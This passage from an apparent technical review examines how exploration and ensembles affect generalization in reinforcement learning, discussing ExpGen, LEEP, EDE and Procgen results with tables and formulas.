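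Zisselman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a variant they tried on Maze. They trained an ensemble of policies without any penalty and took a uniformly random action whenever the policies disagreed. This scored 6.2 on new mazes after 25 million steps, compared with 5.6 for PPO and 6.6 for LEEP. Acting randomly when the policies disagree can therefore produce more than half of LEEP's improvement over PPO without linking the policies during training. PPO with a recurrent memory scored 5.4, so adding memory didn't teach the agent to recover from wrong turns.

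LEEP's four policies are also too few to represent uncertainty well. If a possibility has a 10% chance of being true, four samples will all miss it about 66% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and say it may be hard to scale. They found that training more than four policies would have slowed it down significantly because of limited GPU memory.

### Ensembles that don't rely on random actions

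An ensemble can also help by making better choices. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, train one agent normally, distil it by training fresh networks to copy its behaviour, and average the networks' outputs. Each network makes its own errors in unfamiliar states, and averaging cancels some of them. Under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks and smooth dynamics, they prove a bound on the loss of return in new contexts. Part of this bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of networks. The rest depends on how well the training data cover the possible variations, so a larger ensemble can't remove it.

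The proof concerns deterministic policies, so the benefit doesn't depend on acting randomly. Weltevrede and colleagues tested for the benefit on a robot arm that reaches for a target. The arm's base was at one of four positions on a circle around the target in training, and anywhere on the circle at test time. All the ensembles scored 1.17 in training. At test time, one network scored 0.78, ten scored 0.86 and 100 scored 0.98. Training a single network on eight positions raised its test score to 1.11, so doubling the number of contexts helped more than using 100 networks.

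They also distilled a PPO agent trained on Four Rooms, a grid world whose layout changes between episodes. An ensemble of ten networks distilled on varied data scored 0.84 on new layouts, compared with 0.74 for the original agent and 0.72 for a single distilled network. Collecting the varied data by starting episodes with a period of pure exploration took about 12% as many environment steps as training the original agent, far fewer than training ten agents would take. In Four Rooms, though, the networks output action probabilities, so averaging them also makes the policy more random where the networks disagree. The gain could come from either effect.

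LEEP's penalty may help for another reason. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*, train two PPO policies together and penalize each for differing from the other. They suggest that this stops the policies from relying on irrelevant features. In their example, coins happen to be on the right in one policy's red levels and on the left in its blue-green ones, so the policy learns to use the background colour. The other policy's levels don't have this pattern, so matching its behaviour discourages the first policy from relying on colour.

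Xie and colleagues report consistent improvements on new levels. They also prove a lower bound on held-out performance that rises as a policy becomes less sensitive to irrelevant features, but they assume that levels differ only in appearance. The bound therefore doesn't cover Maze, where each level has a different layout and needs a different route.

In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes competing policies and environments, and the method keeps an archive of each. It then assigns probabilities to the archived policies so that the mixture has the best worst-case performance over the archived environments. This keeps older policies in use when the latest one can no longer handle earlier environments. The probabilities depend on performance in known environments, so the agent can't use them to recognize when a particular state is unfamiliar.

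*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) instead changes the behaviour that the agent copies. The researchers trained one policy to imitate experts who played 200 levels of Maze and Heist without some of the information normally available, and another to imitate experts with full information. Both did about equally well on the training levels, but on new levels the first policy kept improving while the second overfitted and got slightly worse. An expert who can't see the whole solution has to search for it, so the demonstrations include the searching and recovery that an agent rarely practises once it has memorized its training levels.

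## Maze and Heist: a separate exploration policy used at test time

An agent can memorize mazes it can't see. Zisselman and colleagues tested this on Procgen's Maze by hiding the walls and the cheese, so that the agent saw only its own position. They gave the agent a memory and trained it with PPO on 128 mazes. It learned to solve 85% of them, but on new mazes it did about as well as random play, and its score there never rose above the untrained network's during training.

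By trying to move and noticing whether its position changed, the agent could still recognize a familiar maze from its own path and follow a memorized route. Many methods for Procgen train agents to ignore features that don't matter, such as colours, and this works well in games like BigFish. But the right route through a maze depends on the layout, and an agent that can detect the layout can memorize it.

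Zisselman and colleagues changed the reward instead of the observation. They trained a policy to visit as much of each maze as possible and found that this skill carried over to new mazes. At test time, their method, Explore to Generalize (ExpGen), switches to this exploration policy whenever the reward-seeking policies in an ensemble disagree.

### A reward for visiting new places

The exploration policy maximizes state-visitation entropy within an episode. Computing this entropy exactly would require the probability of every possible screen, so Zisselman and colleagues estimate it from distances. If the agent keeps returning to the same places, each screen has close neighbours among the earlier ones, and the estimate is low. The reward at step $t$ is

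$$r_I(s_t)=\ln\big\lVert s_t-s_t^{k\text{-NN}}\big\rVert_2,$$

where $s_t$ is the current screen, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th closest of the screens from earlier in the episode. They chose $k=2$.

In Maze only the mouse moves, so any two screens that show it in clearly different places should be about equally far apart. The reward then roughly counts the visits to each position, up to the first $k$. The average training scores of 17.5 for $k=1$, 33.9 for $k=2$ and 50.2 for $k=3$ fit this reading. Rewarding a second visit makes sense in a maze because the agent has to walk back out of dead ends.

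Exploring well also requires memory. At a fork with two dead ends, the agent should go one way, come back and then go the other. An agent that remembers what it has tried can do this without acting randomly, as in the two identical-looking rooms. Zisselman and colleagues therefore gave the exploration policy a recurrent network. They left memory out of the reward-seeking policies because it made those policies overfit more on Maze and the platform game Jumper.

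Unlike the exploration reward, an action-entropy bonus would reward random turns at the fork for being unpredictable, even if they kept leading back to the same dead end.

The exploration policy learns to avoid the cheese instead of solving the maze, because reaching the cheese ends the episode, which stops further exploration reward.

### Two gaps in different units

Zisselman and colleagues compared this policy with ordinary reward-seeking agents, training both on 200 levels. They measured each generalization gap as the fall in score from training levels to new ones, as a percentage of the training score, averaged over four runs:

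| Game | Gap, exploration | Gap, reward seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Exploration had the smaller percentage gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. But the percentages measure different rewards, and each depends on the zero point of its scale. PPO's score on Maze falls from 9.1 in training to 5.6 on new levels, a drop of about 38%. An agent trained without seeing the screen scores 5, so the same drop removes 85% of PPO's advantage over that agent. A fair comparison would need a similar baseline for exploration, such as the exploration score of random play.

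The logarithm also makes the percentage gap depend on the scale of the pixel values. Doubling every pixel value would add $\ln 2$ to the exploration reward at each step, which would change the percentage gap even if the policy behaved exactly as before on both sets of levels.

The 1.7% figure is also uncertain. The paper's appendix lists training and test scores of 33.9 and 31.3 for the chosen setting, a gap of 7.7%. With other values of $k$, the gap on Maze ranges from 12.7% to 19.7%. All of these gaps are well below 38.8%.

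An agent's absolute performance matters more than its generalization gap. Zisselman and colleagues compared their agent with the well-known rule of covering a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. The agent earned over 90% of the rule's exploration score and covered every reachable part of 70% of the mazes, which is good evidence of a real skill on Maze. The agent earned 60% of the reference score on Jumper and 80% on Miner, but these results are harder to interpret because the reference scores included places the agent probably couldn't reach.

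### Ten votes and an explorer

ExpGen trains ten reward-seeking networks separately with PPO, using the standard small entropy bonus. Unlike LEEP's policies, the networks are not penalized for disagreeing. At each step of a test episode, every network samples an action. If enough of them choose the same one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps, about two on average, before the networks sample again.

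The number of exploration steps is random to prevent loops. If the explorer always took exactly one step, it might move the agent out of a corridor, only for the networks to agree on an action that moves it straight back in, and this could repeat for the rest of the episode.

On Maze the threshold is six votes out of ten. An episode in a new maze might start with the mouse in a corridor with one way out. Nine networks vote to go right, so it does. At a fork the vote is four for up, four for right and two for down, so the explorer takes the mouse up for three steps. The networks still disagree, so the explorer continues to a dead end, brings the mouse back and enters the branch it hasn't tried. From the next corner, the route to the cheese resembles routes from training. Eight networks vote for the same move, and they keep agreeing until the mouse reaches the cheese. The networks have to take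 the last step because the explorer would turn away from the cheese.

The method fails if the networks agree on a wrong action, because the explorer then never takes over. This could happen often, since all ten networks train on the same 200 levels and may learn the same mistakes. The networks also train without the explorer, so they aren't trained to act from the states where it leaves them. *Explore-Go* addresses this weakness by exploring during training.

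### Scores on all 16 games

The next table gives average scores over ten runs on new levels, after training each policy on 200 levels for 25 million steps. IDAAC, the best earlier method on Procgen as a whole, uses separate networks for the policy and the value estimates and discourages the policy from relying on irrelevant features. The last column shows ExpGen with its ten networks trained with IDAAC instead of PPO.

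| Game | Votes needed | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Miner | 2 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Plunder | 2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 2 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
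| Chaser | 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Climber | 2 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Ninja | 2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| StarPilot | 1 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| FruitBot | 1 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| BossFight | 1 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CoinRun | 1 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Leaper | 1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

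Maze and Heist give a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, so average scores translate directly into success rates. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels, compared with 56% and 24% for PPO. These gains are large, and the standard deviation of the score between ExpGen's runs was only 0.2 on both games. The Heist result is even better when compared with random play, which Keshari found scores 3.15 on new levels. PPO's score of 2.4 is below that, while ExpGen's 7.4 is more than double it.

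In most other games, the explorer rarely acted. Zisselman and colleagues tuned how many networks had to agree on an action in each game before it was used in place of the explorer's. In five games the best threshold was one, which any vote meets, so the explorer never acted. In seven more it was two. Ten networks choosing uniformly at random among 15 buttons would produce at least one matching pair 98% of the time, so if any matching pair is enough, the explorer would almost never act at that threshold either. It could have acted regularly only in Maze, Heist, Jumper and BigFish. ExpGen beat PPO in all four, but the results from the other 12 games provide little evidence about exploration at test time.

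On StarPilot, ExpGen scored 6.1 points higher than PPO without using the explorer, so the gain must come from the ensemble or from differences in training. Such differences are possible because Zisselman and colleagues took most competitors' scores from earlier papers. On Plunder, ExpGen scored 2.3 points lower than PPO on new levels, but it also scored only 5.8 on the training levels, against 9.4 for PPO, so its networks seem to have learned the game less well. After 50 million steps, the gap on new levels had shrunk to 0.9 points.

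The claim that ExpGen substantially outperforms LEEP on all games is slightly too strong. LEEP scored higher on Leaper, although the difference is well within the variation between runs, and was ahead on Dodgeball after 50 million steps.

Combining ExpGen with IDAAC keeps most of the gains from both. IDAAC alone raises scores on BigFish and Plunder, where ignoring irrelevant features helps, but not on Maze. The combination matches IDAAC on BigFish and Plunder and still scores 7.8 on Maze and 7.2 on Heist. Zisselman and colleagues estimate that it has about a 60% chance of beating IDAAC alone on a randomly chosen game. Dodgeball remains unsolved, and the best method they list for it, which augments the training images, scored 4.2 on a scale that runs to 19.

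They appear to have compared settings by their scores on new levels, which could inflate small differences such as those on Ninja or CaveFlyer. This can't explain the result on Maze, because ExpGen scored between 7.8 and 8.3 there for all ten values of $k$ they tried in the exploration reward.

No independent group seems to have published a rerun of these experiments by late 2026. Keshari cites ExpGen as evidence that exploring at test time can be useful, but didn't test it. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, don't use a separate explorer and report overall results that match or exceed the best earlier ones. Their network combines information from several frames, and their method explores by randomly varying the policy network's parameters.

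### How much the explorer contributes

ExpGen needs much more training than LEEP. Its ten networks and explorer each train for 25 million steps, about 275 million in total, while LEEP's four policies share 25 million. Zisselman and colleagues reply that longer training wouldn't have helped the competing methods. They trained IDAAC for 100 million steps on Maze and Jumper, and its score on new levels stopped improving at around 25 million and sometimes fell. A smaller ExpGen ensemble also works almost as well. Four networks average 8.0 on Maze, and ten average 8.2.

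The ensemble that acts randomly when its networks disagree provides a better answer to the objection about extra training. It needs nearly as much training as ExpGen but scores 6.2 on new mazes, well below ExpGen's 8.2 in the same comparison. Most of ExpGen's gain on Maze therefore comes from directed exploration. This comparison is also the most convincing evidence that the exploration skill transfers, because it measures the skill's effect in ordinary reward and avoids comparing gaps in different units.

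Zisselman and colleagues also asked whether a single policy could do the same job if they added the exploration reward to the ordinary one:

$$r_{\text{total}}=\beta\,r_I+(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{ext}},$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the game's own reward. They tried five values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.9 with several discount factors, training for 50 million steps on Maze. The best combination, $\beta=0.1$ with a discount factor of 0.5, did better than PPO but worse than ExpGen. With that discount factor, cheese ten steps away is worth only a thousandth of its full value. The agent is therefore mostly exploring until it gets close, which resembles what ExpGen does with separate policies.

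Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, analyse single policies of this kind, trained on reward plus a bonus for state-visitation entropy. They prove a worst-case guarantee against changed rewards, similar to the one for action entropy in the bandit. With $S$ states, an entropy coefficient $\alpha$ and an adversary's budget $\epsilon$, the worst-case return of a policy $\pi$ is

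$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\alpha\big(\mathcal{H}(d^\pi)-\ln S\big)-\epsilon,$$

where $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy visits. This version includes the constant that Eysenbach and Levine's theorem leaves out. The adversary does the most damage by cutting rewards in the states the agent visits most, so the agent protects itself by spreading its time over more places. With an action-entropy bonus, the agent can protect itself while still following one main path.

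Ashlag and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated robot arm and an obstacle on its best path. An agent trained with action entropy varies its movements around a single path and tends to hit the obstacle, while one trained with state-visitation entropy often goes around it.

For changed dynamics they have only a lower bound, and they prove that no bonus of this type can give the exact worst-case return. If every reward is zero, for example, the return is zero under any dynamics, so a bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics would have to be zero too. As with Eysenbach and Levine's robust set, the lower bound may not cover a new wall, in this case because the wall cuts off a state the policy used to visit. So this theory gives a reason to prefer covering many states, but it doesn't explain why an explorer trained on 200 mazes can explore others.

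### Why exploration is harder to memorize

Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration generalizes because it doesn't depend on rewards. If two mazes have the same walls but the cheese is in different places, a reward-seeking agent needs a different route in each, while an explorer can take the same route through both. The exploration policy then contains no information about where the rewards were in training. This matters because known results bound how much a learner can overfit by how much information its policy contains about the training data.

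This explanation is incomplete. In Maze the exploration policy does depend on the position of the cheese, because the agent has to avoid touching it. The best tour also depends on the walls, and the hidden-wall experiment shows that a network with memory can memorize them. The exploration policy could have memorized 200 tours in the same way. Zisselman and colleagues leave open whether exploration policies are less sensitive to changes in dynamics, which in Maze include changes in the position of the walls.

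A more likely reason, at least in Maze, is that the simple rule of following the right-hand wall explores almost every maze well. An agent that follows it earns nearly the maximum exploration reward, so it gains little from memorizing particular mazes. The same rule would eventually lead a reward-seeking agent to the cheese, but a memorized short route gets there sooner, and discounting makes an earlier reward worth more. Training for reward therefore favours memorization when there are only 200 training mazes.

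*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, a later paper from the same group, makes the information argument more precise for policies that imitate an expert. It bounds the average loss of return on new tasks by a sum of terms multiplied by the length of the episode. One of these terms is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I\,|\mathcal{A}|\,\ln(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\delta$ sets the confidence level and $I$ measures how much the expert's internal state reveals about the task. Cutting $I$ to a quarter therefore helps as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

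The bound is too loose to predict scores. With 200 mazes, four actions, $\delta=0.05$ and $I=1$, the term is about 0.30, ignoring constants that the paper omits. The bound multiplies this term by the episode length, so it exceeds the largest possible return of 1 after four steps. The Maze and Heist experiments do support the direction of the effect. They are also consistent with the failure of the hidden-wall agent, because that agent replayed the same 128 mazes until it knew them, while the blindfolded expert has to search for the way.

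### Exploring where mistakes are costly

Nothing in Maze or Heist can kill the agent, and the score doesn't depend on how long it takes to reach the goal, so a detour lowers the score only if time runs out. ExpGen's advantage would be smaller on a task that rewards speed.

ExpGen could lose its entire advantage over PPO in a task where a mistake can end the episode. If it needed 40 exploratory steps per maze and each had a 1% chance of ending the episode in failure, the agent would survive all 40 only 67% of the time. Its success rate would fall from 83% to about 56%, the same as PPO's.

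On familiar levels, the explorer should learn to avoid whatever ends the episode, because death cuts off its exploration reward. But it never sees the game's own rewards, so it doesn't learn to avoid damage that leaves the episode running. It might also fail to recognize a new danger on an unfamiliar level. ExpGen's results on games with hazards provide little evidence about these risks, because the explorer rarely or never acts at the thresholds tuned for CoinRun, Leaper and Ninja.

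In a workshop abstract, Zisselman and colleagues describe the exploratory actions as "guaranteed to generalize". In the full paper, they say only that these actions generalize well, which is all the experiments support. They also warn that exploration at test time needs safeguards where a wrong action can lead to disaster. They suggest, but haven't tested, training a second ensemble to estimate each action's advantage and excluding actions that its members agree are bad. This could work for dangers that look like those in training. But the exploration policy takes over in states where the reward-seeking networks disagree, and the estimates of which actions are safe may be unreliable in those states too.

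## A small grid, Procgen and Crafter: exploring more during training

An agent can also do all its exploring during training and then act on its best estimates at test time. This avoids the risk of exploratory actions in an unfamiliar place, but it helps only if the agent learns something that the training tasks don't require. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue that this happens and that researchers have focused too much on how networks represent images, and they start with an example that uses neither images nor a network.

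### A corner the agent never needs to visit

The world is a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner. Reaching the top right corner gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and any other step gives a reward of -0.04. At test time, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, and nothing else changes.

The agents use Q-learning, which here keeps a table with one value for each of the four moves in each cell. After taking action $a$ in cell $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in cell $s'$, the agent makes the update

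$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One group of agents explored with the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the action with the highest value otherwise. The other group used an upper confidence bound (UCB) and took the action with the largest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a)}},$$

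where $t$ is the total number of steps so far and $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has taken that action in that cell. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions, and $c$ sets its size.

Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each rule, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and kept the setting with the best test results. At test time, all agents took the action with the highest value. Both kinds of agent quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the UCB agents found the best route in nearly every run, while the $\varepsilon$-greedy agents did much worse and varied a lot between runs.

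This happened because the $\varepsilon$-greedy agents had poor value estimates for cells away from the training route. The reward of 2 first enters the table next to the goal, and each update carries it back by only one step. It has to travel back along the four cells of the top row for the training task, but through eight cells to guide an agent from the bottom left corner. The agent has no reason to visit most of those eight cells once it knows the training route.

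Even a small error in the estimates can cause a failure. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the experiment, the best move in the bottom left corner is worth 0.75, and walking into the wall is worth 0.63. If the agent reverses this ranking, it walks into the wall until the episode times out after 250 steps, and scores −10 instead of 1.72.

Taking more random actions didn't solve the problem. The best $\varepsilon$ was 0.9, the highest value tested, and it was still far worse than UCB. Random exploration repeats actions that the agent has already tried many times, whereas UCB keeps returning to the ones it has tried least. The best UCB setting, $c=45$, is so large that after 100,000 steps, an action the agent has tried 1,000 times still has a bonus of 4.8, more than twice the largest reward. The UCB agent therefore spent most of its training evening out how often it tried each action.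 It could still learn the best route, because the update uses the best next action even if the agent takes a different one.

Jiang and colleagues support this explanation with a known bound on Q-learning. The bound on the number of steps needed to learn accurate values everywhere is inversely proportional to how often the agent takes its rarest action in its rarest state. If that happens once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 1,000, the bound is ten times as large. Values near the training start become accurate sooner because every episode begins there, so an agent can solve the training task while its other values are still wrong. The bound makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because it assumes that the agent explores in the same way throughout, which isn't true of UCB.

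The original failure came partly from one-step updates, which spread information slowly, and not only from poor exploration. A policy-gradient method with an action-entropy bonus did better than $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learning and worse than UCB. Its results changed little for bonus coefficients from 0 to 0.9, so the bonus probably wasn't the main reason it beat Q-learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it did better because it learns from whole episodes, which carries the reward back to every cell on the path at once. Sarsa(λ) also updates the whole path, and with ordinary $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration it did better than the policy-gradient method but worse than UCB.

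A second grid, of seven by seven cells, tests changed dynamics. At test time, a gust of wind blows the agent two cells off course with a probability of 40%. The results were similar. The UCB agent hasn't learned to plan for wind, but it can reach the goal from wherever the wind leaves it. Wider experience may have helped the pushing robot in the same way when researchers displaced its puck.

### Separating ignorance from chance

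An agent that sees images rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so it can't count its visits. Jiang and colleagues instead measure how much several predictions disagree, in a method called Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE).

The bonus should reflect only epistemic uncertainty, but a family of game levels also contains aleatoric uncertainty. Two levels can show the agent the same screen and then lead to different returns, so the return stays unpredictable however often the agent sees that screen.

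EDE builds on QR-DQN, a version of the deep Q-network from the guessing game. Instead of an average return, QR-DQN predicts a distribution of returns, which it describes by $N$ quantiles. EDE adds an ensemble of $M$ output layers, or heads, on top of a shared network. The heads start from different random weights and train on different batches of experience. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be head $i$'s prediction of quantile $j$ for some action, $\bar\theta_j$ the average of that quantile over the heads, and $Q$ the average of all the predictions. Then

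$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\bar\theta_j-Q\big)^2.$$

The epistemic part measures how far the heads disagree about each quantile. The aleatoric part measures how spread out the returns are according to the heads' average prediction. The Procgen experiments used 200 quantiles and five heads, but two of each are enough for an example:

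| Action | Head 1 predicts | Head 2 predicts | Average | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known gamble | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| A little-known action | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Some of each | 2 and 6 | 4 and 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

EDE takes the action with the largest $Q+\varphi\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$. With $\varphi=1$, the three actions score 5, 7 and 6, so the agent tries the little-known one. If the bonus used the total variance instead, they would score 10, 7 and 7.2. The agent would choose the gamble and keep choosing it, because further data wouldn't reduce the gamble's bonus.

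The sum of the two parts is the variance of the predicted return, though the paper calls it the variance of the Q-value. For the gamble, both heads give a Q-value of 5, so the variance of the Q-value is 0, but the sum is 25. The mislabeling doesn't affect the algorithm, which uses only the epistemic part.

During training, 64 copies of the agent (actors) play in parallel with the same network but different bonuses. With the published settings, the multiplier on $\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ ranges from about 18 for the most exploratory actor to about 0.5 for the least. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalized exploration (TEE). It is meant to keep the training data varied after the agent has learned to play well, since a network can lose what it learned about states that no longer appear in the data.

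None of this rewards action entropy, which is zero for each actor on Procgen because the current estimates fully determine its choice.

### EDE on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues followed the usual Procgen protocol, with five seeds, and tuned EDE's settings only on BigFish. On new levels, EDE's median score was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) was more than twice QR-DQN's.

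They also tested parts of the method separately. Adding the epistemic bonus to QR-DQN helped more than adding TEE with random exploration, and the full method did better than either. Another variant repeated each random action for several steps, which makes exploration more persistent but doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. It barely improved on QR-DQN. NoisyNet, which adds trainable noise to the network's weights, was the best of the alternatives but still well below EDE.

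Replacing the epistemic bonus with one for total uncertainty substantially lowered scores on both training and new levels. This is the best evidence for separating the two parts of uncertainty, because the rest of the agent stayed the same. An ensemble of ordinary deep Q-networks, which can't separate them, did worse than a single network with random exploration, although such ensembles explore well on Atari games.

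EDE's success varies greatly between games, as its scores alongside PPO's show:

| Game | PPO, training | EDE, training | PPO, new levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 15.9 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| BigFish | 9.2 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 46.9 | 24.9 | 49.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
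| Heist | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.7 |

On new levels, EDE beat PPO in eight of the 16 games and lost in the other eight. Jiang and colleagues report a higher median and interquartile mean for EDE than for IDAAC, but in their table of individual games EDE beats IDAAC in only five. The IDAAC scores in that table come from runs tuned for each game, so the overall comparison may have used lower IDAAC scores.

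EDE did worst on some of the games where exploring at test time helped most. On new levels it scored 3.4 on Maze and 1.5 on Heist, while ExpGen scored 8.3 and 7.4. On Dodgeball, which ExpGen did not solve, EDE scored 13.3 and ExpGen scored 2.9.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that Maze, Heist, Miner and Chaser require planning over many steps, which methods based on value estimates handle badly. Another possible explanation is that EDE gets stuck when it always takes the highest-value action. Keshari's PPO agents scored about as low on Miner when they stopped sampling their actions. Testing EDE with a few random actions would show whether this is the problem.

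### Better training or better transfer

Exploration can raise scores on new levels by helping the agent learn the training levels better, or by teaching it things that the training levels don't require, as in the grid. Jiang and colleagues say both may happen at once.

The Procgen scores mostly support the first explanation. In all eight games where EDE beat PPO on new levels, it also beat PPO on the *training* levels. On Climber and Jumper it learned the training levels better but did no better on new levels, and on Heist it matched PPO in training but did worse on new levels. BigFish and Dodgeball are the best candidates for a separate benefit. EDE's training scores on these games are about three times PPO's, but they drop no more than PPO's on new levels (5.4 against 5.5 points on BigFish, and 2.6 against 3.7 on Dodgeball).

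PPO and EDE are very different algorithms, so even these cases can't show what exploration contributed. A cleaner test would compare EDE and QR-DQN at points where their training scores are equal. If EDE still did better on new levels, better training couldn't fully explain its advantage.

Among seven other algorithms, all related to PPO, those that did best in training also did best on new levels in many Procgen games. In those games, a gain in training came with a nearly equal gain on new levels. Most of the exceptions were games that current methods had either nearly mastered or hardly learned.

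Jiang and colleagues also tested whether agents train badly because they don't know which level they are playing. They gave a deep Q-network each training level's number as an extra input, and its training scores didn't improve. Ghosh and colleagues' account of generalization concerns uncertainty about new levels, so this result doesn't count against it.

Crafter, a survival game with a newly generated world in every episode, can only provide evidence of better training. The supply of worlds is practically endless, and the benchmark has no held-out set. These are the scores after one million steps, averaged over ten runs:

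| Method | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow (an extension of the deep Q-network) | 4.3% ± 0.2 |
| PPO | 4.6% ± 0.3 |
| DreamerV2 (learns a model of the world) | 10.0% ± 1.2 |
| EDE | 11.7% ± 1.0 |
| LSTM-SPCNN (a specialized, much larger network) | 12.1% ± 0.8 |

EDE nearly tripled the score of Rainbow, the agent it was built on. Jiang and colleagues say they changed only the exploration, but they also doubled the batch size, replaced the way Rainbow represents return distributions and removed its prioritized replay of past experience. Exploration is still the most likely cause of such a large gain. This version of EDE draws a random value for each action, with a spread proportional to the epistemic uncertainty, instead of adding a bonus. It therefore acts randomly only where it lacks data, much as the best agent in the two mirror-image trees does.

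### Levels the agent could never have reached

Exploration helps directly in the grid because the agent can visit the test corner during training and learn what to do there. But an agent cannot reach a new maze, however thoroughly it explores the 200 training mazes.

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024, revised for publication in 2026), Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues use this difference to define two kinds of test. A state is *reachable* if some policy could encounter it during training, and a context is reachable if it starts in a reachable state. The definition assumes that the agent can see everything that affects the rewards and dynamics, so the layout of the current maze is part of the state. A new layout is then unreachable, because the agent can't change the walls by moving.

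By this definition, the test corner in the grid is a reachable context. An agent that has learned the best action in every reachable state will do perfectly in every reachable context, even if it has memorized those actions in a table. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore question whether this should count as generalization. Unreachable contexts are harder, because the agent never sees any of their states in training. *Explore-Go*, an earlier paper from the same group, traces the distinction to the group's 2023 work, which found that exploring more could help in unreachable contexts too.

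They explain this benefit with a small example. The agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. Extra connections let the agent move directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next.

Suppose the agent starts on the top arm when the background is blue, and on a different arm for each of green, red and magenta. The best first move is down on blue and a different direction on each other colour. An agent that sees only these best routes can learn either to move towards the centre or to choose its direction by the colour. Both rules give perfect training scores, but only the first works on the white background used for testing.

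If the agent also visits the other arms in every context, it sees all 16 combinations of colour and arm instead of four. Blue then appears equally often with each of the four best moves, so colour no longer predicts the best move. The agent has to use its position instead, and that rule carries over to white. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, where an image classifier is trained on altered copies of its pictures, such as recoloured ones, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Here the agent produces the extra examples itself by moving around.

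In their experiment, which averaged results over 100 seeds, PPO solved all four training contexts but often failed on white. Agents that began each training episode with some random steps learned more slowly but ended with similar training scores and did much better on white. The PPO agents had an entropy bonus with the usual coefficient of 0.01, but it wasn't enough to break the link between colour and action.

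### Why the extra states need accurate values

An agent that visits more states can still learn the wrong values for them. Suppose an exploring agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the best move is worth 0.9. The agent has never tried that move, and its network estimates the move's value as 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the training target for $s$ is then 0.27 instead of 0.81. To fit the wrong target, the network may have to rely on an accidental combination of colour and position, in which case exploration has replaced one misleading pattern with another.

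Weltevrede and colleagues observed both effects in Four Rooms, the grid world they also used in their work on ensembles. They added a small share of random transitions to the experience of a deep Q-network. Training scores stayed about the same, and scores on new layouts rose slightly. However, the average error of the agent's value estimates over all reachable states also rose.

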